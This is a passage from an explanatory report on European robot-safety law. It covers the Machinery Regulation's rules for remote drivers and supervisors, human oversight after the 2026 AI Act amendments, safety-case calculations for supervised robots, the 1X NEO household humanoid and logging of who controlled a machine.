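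German law instead places most of this remaining risk on the keeper. This can also reward safety if insurers charge less for safer vehicles and keepers consider premiums when they buy. Residual liability for manufacturers has a clearer advantage when manufacturers can tell which robots are safer but buyers and insurers cannot. The choice between the two rules would make little difference to a company that develops its own driving software and keeps the fleet, because it would pay under either.

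## The EU Machinery Regulation and the safety case for a supervised robot

Product-safety law sets out what a manufacturer must do before selling a machine, while liability rules determine who pays after an accident. For many robots in Europe, the main product-safety law will soon be the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It takes effect on 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from a French body that tracks workplace risks. The old directive treated every moving machine as having a driver, but the Regulation also covers driverless machines and defines the person who supervises them.

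The Regulation applies to machines such as self-driving warehouse carts. It excludes road vehicles, aircraft and military machines, so it would not have applied to the robotaxis or the Predator B.

### Drivers and supervisors

Under the Regulation, a "driver" is an operator responsible for a machine's movement, who may guide it by remote control. "Autonomous mobile machinery" has a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions within its area "without permanent interaction of an operator". A "supervisor" is the person responsible for supervising such a machine through a "supervisory function", a remote device that provides information or alerts and accepts a limited set of orders.

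The storeroom arm from the first section stays in one place, so these rules do not cover it, although the general rules on control systems would. If the company mounted the arm on a self-driving base, the operator would become a supervisor in the legal sense.

The supervisory function may only let the supervisor stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. It must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see where the machine is moving and working, directly or through a camera, and when the protective devices are operational. The screen must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and alert them to dangers that require intervention. The machine must not be able to run unless the supervisory function is active. This condition only requires the function to be active, so the machine may run while the supervisor is looking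 at something else.

Read literally, the condition that the supervisor can see also applies to the stop command, so a supervisor whose camera failed would be unable to stop the machine just when stopping it would be wise. This is very unlikely to be the intention, and another rule requires the emergency stop to be available at all times. A sensible design would stop the machine automatically when the supervisor loses the view.

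Robots that ask for advice are hard to fit into this scheme. If the mobile arm finds a box in its path and asks whether the box is empty, answering is not one of the supervisor's three permitted actions. If the answer makes a waiting robot start moving, an inspector might treat it as a remote start, and the supervisor would have to be able to see the area. A person who steers the robot around the box and on to its next job is probably acting as a driver, as in the German rules for remote driving.

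A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. The Regulation does not set that time limit. A cart moving at 1.5 metres a second with a limit of half a second would travel 75 centimetres before it began to brake, so the manufacturer has to choose the limit together with the speed.

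The most important rule for responsibility is that an autonomous machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor orders an action remotely. It must either work in an enclosed, protected zone or detect people, animals and obstacles near it, and it must do both if the risks require it. If a supervisor starts the cart without noticing a colleague behind it and the cart hits the colleague, the supervisor has made a mistake, but the cart has probably failed a legal requirement too.

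### Human oversight after the 2026 amendments

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the company that uses the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Both articles were going to apply to machines whose safety depended on AI.

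In July 2026 the European Union changed this with a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. To avoid overlapping rules, it moved the Machinery Regulation to a different part of the AI Act's annex. Only a few of the Act's provisions now apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery, and Articles 14 and 26 are not among them. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including human oversight. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

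The Act's own rules for AI in regulated products start on the same date, so the move itself does not delay them. From January 2027 until the new requirements apply, manufacturers will have to follow the Machinery Regulation's rules on supervisors, but not the Act's more detailed rules on oversight.

*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the list of provisions that the Commission must carry over. The list includes the design rules, quality management, log keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The manufacturer's duty to make oversight possible will therefore move into machinery law, but the Commission does not have to carry over Article 26, which requires the operating company to appoint someone competent. This omission matters because the operating company usually decides how many robots one person supervises. Member states may still make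 their own rules to protect people who use machines, and employers have duties under workplace law.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers* objects to the whole move because AI increasingly does the work of mechanical safeguards and can kill someone if it fails. EUROGIP is more neutral and says the result will depend on what the Commission writes. The amendment requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, so the design rules should survive, but Social Europe's objection is more persuasive about Article 26.

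### What the evidence must show in each mode

The Machinery Regulation requires a risk assessment. Engineers in other fields often go further and write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The claims they must prove depend on the mode of control.

| Mode | What the safety case must show |
|---|---|
| Manual control | The operator can see enough, the controls are clear, the link fails safely, and the operator has the training and attention the task needs |
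| Supervisory control | The same whenever the operator steers, and also that someone or something detects faults, that there is time to intervene, that one person can manage the robots assigned to them, and that the robot resists bad commands |
| Autonomous operation | The robot stays safe if nobody comes to its rescue |

For manual control, much of the evidence concerns the console. The Regulation requires controls to move in a way that matches their effect. If one control does several jobs, the machine must clearly display which one it will do and require confirmation where necessary. This rule addresses designs like the lever at Nogales, which worked the camera's iris on one console and the fuel supply on the other. When a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for their stop controls. The manufacturer should test these features with ordinary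 operators at the longest delay the system permits, because almost any console would look safe with a skilled engineer on a fast connection.

A supervisory safety case that relies on a person to prevent harm needs a time budget:

t_detect + t_wait + t_understand + t_link + t_stop < t_harm

This is the first section's test of whether a person could have intervened in time, plus t_wait, the time until the supervisor is free. Suppose a container begins to slip from the gripper and will fall in 10 seconds. Detecting the slip takes 1 second, understanding it takes 6, the link adds 0.3 and stopping the arm takes 0.7. A supervisor who is free can stop the arm after 8 seconds, 2 seconds before the container would fall, but one who is busy with another robot for the next 30 seconds would be too late.

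If a supervisor has ten robots and each needs a minute of help three times an hour, the supervisor is busy for half of every hour. With five robots, the supervisor is busy for a quarter of it. The safety case has to state the maximum number of robots per person, and the operating company should not be able to raise that number just to save on wages.

The Regulation also requires manufacturers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which is a sensible response to the out-of-the-loop problem. A safety case that relies on an operator watching a screen for eight hours would conflict with this rule. An alert can reduce the need for constant watching, but the manufacturer must then show that the robot detects the faults that should trigger it.

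In autonomous operation, nobody compensates for a robot's mistakes. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that acts as intended 99 per cent of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements. Most of these would be harmless, like putting a cup in the wrong place, so the safety case has to count the dangerous ones separately. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a robot causes less than one serious injury per 100 years of use, a manufacturer would need about 300 robot-years without a serious injury. A company could feasibly do this by running 300 robots for a year, but a major software update might make the old evidence irrelevant.

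### When the person and the robot make the same mistake

For a fleet of robots that request help, the robotaxi calculation for bad advice needs one more factor, the number of requests:

harmful events = requests × P(wrong answer) × P(robot accepts it) × P(someone is exposed)

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a company has 1,000 household robots, and each asks a remote worker for help five times a day. That makes 1,825,000 requests a year. If 1 per cent of the answers are wrong, the robots accept 10 per cent of the wrong answers, and someone is in a position to be hurt in 1 per cent of those cases, the company should expect about 18 harmful events a year.

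Multiplying the average rates assumes that the worker and the robot fail independently. They often won't, because the worker usually sees the scene through the robot's cameras, and a smear on the lens can mislead them both. In the next table, the average rates are almost the same as before, but 2 per cent of requests come with a poor picture.

| | Clear picture | Poor picture | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
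| Share of requests | 98% | 2% | 100% |
| Worker answers wrongly | 0.4% | 30% | about 1% |
| Robot would accept a wrong answer | 8% | 90% | about 10% |
| Harmful events a year | 5.7 | 98.6 | 104.3 |

The expected harm is almost six times as high because the robot's check fails just when the worker is most likely to be wrong. Testing the workers and the robots separately would still have given nearly the same averages.

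The figures in the table also change what the company should do to prevent these events. Training that halved the workers' errors on clear pictures would prevent about three events a year. If the robot detected every poor picture and stopped, that would prevent almost 99 a year, but it would leave about 100 chores unfinished each day across the fleet. A second sensor that works differently, such as one that measures distance or force, could allow the robots to finish some of those chores.

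A better camera does not help if the robot's question and the worker's answer rest on the same mistake. A robot about to put a plastic bowl on a ceramic hob might ask, "Is the hob off?" The worker sees that it is and answers "Yes", but the hob is still hot. The question and the answer both treat "off" as if it meant "cool". As with the ambiguous question about the school bus in Austin, the designer could have prevented the error by having the robot ask whether the hob was cool or, better still, by adding a temperature sensor.

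The last factor is not independent either. Robots tend to request help when something unusual is in the way, which in a home is often a child or a pet, so people may be exposed more often during requests than at other times. The formula also leaves out errors the robot makes without asking for help. A manufacturer could therefore halve the calculated risk by making the robot ask half as often, even if that made the home more dangerous.

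### A humanoid in the home

Rachman and colleagues cite a projection that manufacturers will ship about 82,000 humanoid robots in 2026, up from about 2,500 in 2024. One new model, 1X's household robot NEO, is 5 feet 6 inches tall and weighs 66 pounds (30 kilograms). OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* reports that 1X had not specified which chores NEO would do fully autonomously at launch.

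1X's product page, *NEO*, describes a robot that works autonomously by default. If the robot does not know a chore, its owner can schedule a session with a remote worker, called a 1X Expert, who the page says can "remotely supervise" it. But Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that these workers wear virtual-reality headsets and teleoperate the robot, which is closer to manual control. The owner can also pilot NEO from anywhere with a phone app and a headset. The robot therefore has three possible controllers, and each needs a different safety case.

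It is unclear whether the Machinery Regulation would apply to such a robot in Europe. The Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. NEO might fit this exclusion because it does housework and connects by Wi-Fi and 5G, and 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) restrict it to personal, domestic use. But it also walks around and learns new tasks, which ordinary household appliances do not. If it counts as an appliance, the Regulation's rules on drivers and supervisors would not protect the family, although they would apply to a similar robot built for a warehouse.

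On NEO's product page, 1X describes a soft body and covered joints, and gives a value below 250 for the head injury criterion, which estimates how badly a blow could injure someone's head. These features help if the robot bumps into a person, but less if it spills hot soup or leaves a toy on the stairs. The page also lists a walking speed of 1.4 metres a second and a maximum running speed of 6.2, at which the robot would have about 20 times as much kinetic energy. A safety case would need to state which speeds the software permits indoors, and whether the limits are the same when a person is steering. The page's figures cannot replace such evidence, because the pre-order terms describe the company's specifications as a general illustration and not a warranty.

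The hardest question about NEO working alone may be what it should do when it cannot continue. A cart can stop and switch off its motors, but a two-legged robot that did so might fall on a child. The Regulation allows a stop that leaves the motors powered, provided the system monitors and maintains the stopped condition. NEO might reach a minimal risk condition by putting down what it is carrying and then sitting or kneeling. 1X would have to show that the robot can do this on a staircase, with a full laundry basket and a low battery.

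When an Expert is steering, the evidence should cover the worker's training, the connection and the workload, as for any manual control, as well as how the robot handles bad commands. Road to VR quotes 1X's chief executive as saying that NEO cannot pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things. This rule is a real safeguard if the software also enforces it against the Expert, but a tired worker can break it if it is only an instruction to staff. A tester could find out which it is by asking an Expert to make NEO pick up a hot pan.

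Privacy can conflict with the Expert's need for a good view. Owners can keep NEO out of certain rooms, and Road to VR mentions that blurring parts of the picture may be possible. Blurring that hid people would protect a family's privacy but make it harder for the Expert to notice a toddler crawling towards the robot's feet. The robot would then have to detect the toddler itself, from the unblurred picture, and stop regardless of the Expert's orders.

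An owner who steers NEO from a hotel abroad is probably the least prepared of the three controllers. The German ordinance on remote driving requires a licence, training and a measured delay, but the owner of a household robot might have none of these. A lower speed limit for owners and a ban on steering the robot near people would partly make up for this.

The people in the room also need to know who is in control. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that NEO's ears light up blue when a remote worker has permission to take over, and that owners can end a task at any time through the app. The light is useful, but it does not show whether the worker or the software will make the next movement, and a visitor may not know what the colour means. A grandparent who does not have the app cannot use it to end a task. Anyone at home should be able to stop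 the robot by pressing a button or saying "stop".

### Recording who was in control

The Machinery Regulation requires two kinds of log. The first records data about "an intervention" and the versions of safety software installed after sale, and must be available for five years. The second records the safety-related decisions of software in machines that learn or change their own behaviour, and its data must be kept for one year. Both logs are only for proving to a national authority that the machine meets the safety requirements. An injured person would need another way to get the data, such as the disclosure rules in the new Product Liability Directive.

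Neither rule expressly requires a record of who was steering. An operator taking over might count as "an intervention", but elsewhere the Regulation uses the word for changes to a machine's software or hardware. The Commission's draft guidance deals with the five-year log in its chapter on cybersecurity, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which also suggests the narrower meaning. A manufacturer that wants to be able to reconstruct an accident should record more than the minimum:

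- every change of mode, with the time someone requested it, the time it took effect and the reason
- which person or program had control, from which console, and who else could have stopped the robot
- each request for help, its exact wording, the robot's own estimate and the answer
- the picture the operator saw and its delay
- each command, what the robot did in response, and any command it refused or changed
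- alarms, stops and lost connections
- the software version and the safety limits in force

The clocks have to agree, because the interval that matters may be less than a second. Suppose the Expert presses a button to hand back control at 14:05:10.0, NEO drops a glass jug at 14:05:10.5, and the software takes over at 14:05:10.8. The Expert was still steering when the jug fell, but may have relaxed their grip, believing the software had taken over. A log that read "Expert session, 14:00 to 14:05" would not show this, nor would one that recorded only the button press. The sequence points to a badly designed handover, since the robot should have told the Expert to keep steering until the software was ready.

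Relying on a single field to show who was in control is risky. Tesla's crash reports listed the automated system as engaged while a remote driver was steering. But recording everything in a home would seriously invade privacy. A reasonable compromise is to keep a permanent record of changes of control but store video only for the seconds around a fall, a collision or an emergency stop, as German law requires for the driving data of remotely driven cars.

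### Standards and guidance

A manufacturer can meet the Regulation's requirements in its own way, but a product that follows a harmonised standard, which the EU has officially referenced, is presumed to comply. EUROGIP reports that no harmonised standards on AI are available under the Machinery Regulation yet. Until they are, manufacturers may use any that the EU has recognised under the AI Act. A draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 50742, matters for any robot that takes commands over a network, because an intruder could also send it commands.

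International bodies have also written standards for particular types of robot. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks and ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. In 2025 ISO was working on another, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must balance actively, which would include many humanoids. UL 4600, a US standard, covers safety cases for autonomous products. NEO does not fit neatly under any one of these standards because it is a household robot that walks, learns and sometimes has a remote driver.

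The Commission is writing a non-binding guide to the Regulation. According to IBF Solutions, it released four approved chapters in November 2026 but was still finalising the notes on autonomous mobile machines, and the editors had not fully approved the section on AI-based safety functions. Less than two months before the Regulation applies, manufacturers have no official explanation of the rules on supervisors.

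### Can a named supervisor hide weak engineering?

A critic could argue that defining a supervisor lets manufacturers avoid making their machines safer. When a risk assessment identifies a danger, the manufacturer can write "the supervisor will intervene" instead of paying for another sensor. On this view, the law would create a moral crumple zone, because the supervisor could be blamed after an accident.

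The Regulation answers most of this well. The robot has to perform its safety functions without the supervisor's help, and reasonably foreseeable human errors must not lead to dangerous situations. Emergency stops are expressly a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them. A manufacturer who relied on a supervisor to prevent ordinary collisions would therefore break the rules. Naming a supervisor also helps in practice, because a person with a defined job can receive training, refuse an excessive workload and be reached when something goes wrong.

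But the Regulation also provides for alerts about dangers that "require the intervention of the supervisor", which implies that the robot will not handle every danger alone. The critic's objection could therefore still apply. Suppose a robot fleet would have 100 accidents a year without supervisors, and the safety case assumes that supervisors will prevent 90 of them. If tired supervisors with too many robots prevent only 50, there will be 50 accidents a year instead of 10, even though the robots perform exactly as the manufacturer promised.

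An assessor can guard against this by asking the manufacturer for the risk both with and without the supervisor. If the risk without the supervisor is unacceptable, the manufacturer should have to prove the supervisor's success rate in realistic conditions, including long quiet shifts and several robots needing help at once. A manufacturer who cannot prove it needs to improve the robot or reduce the area it works in.
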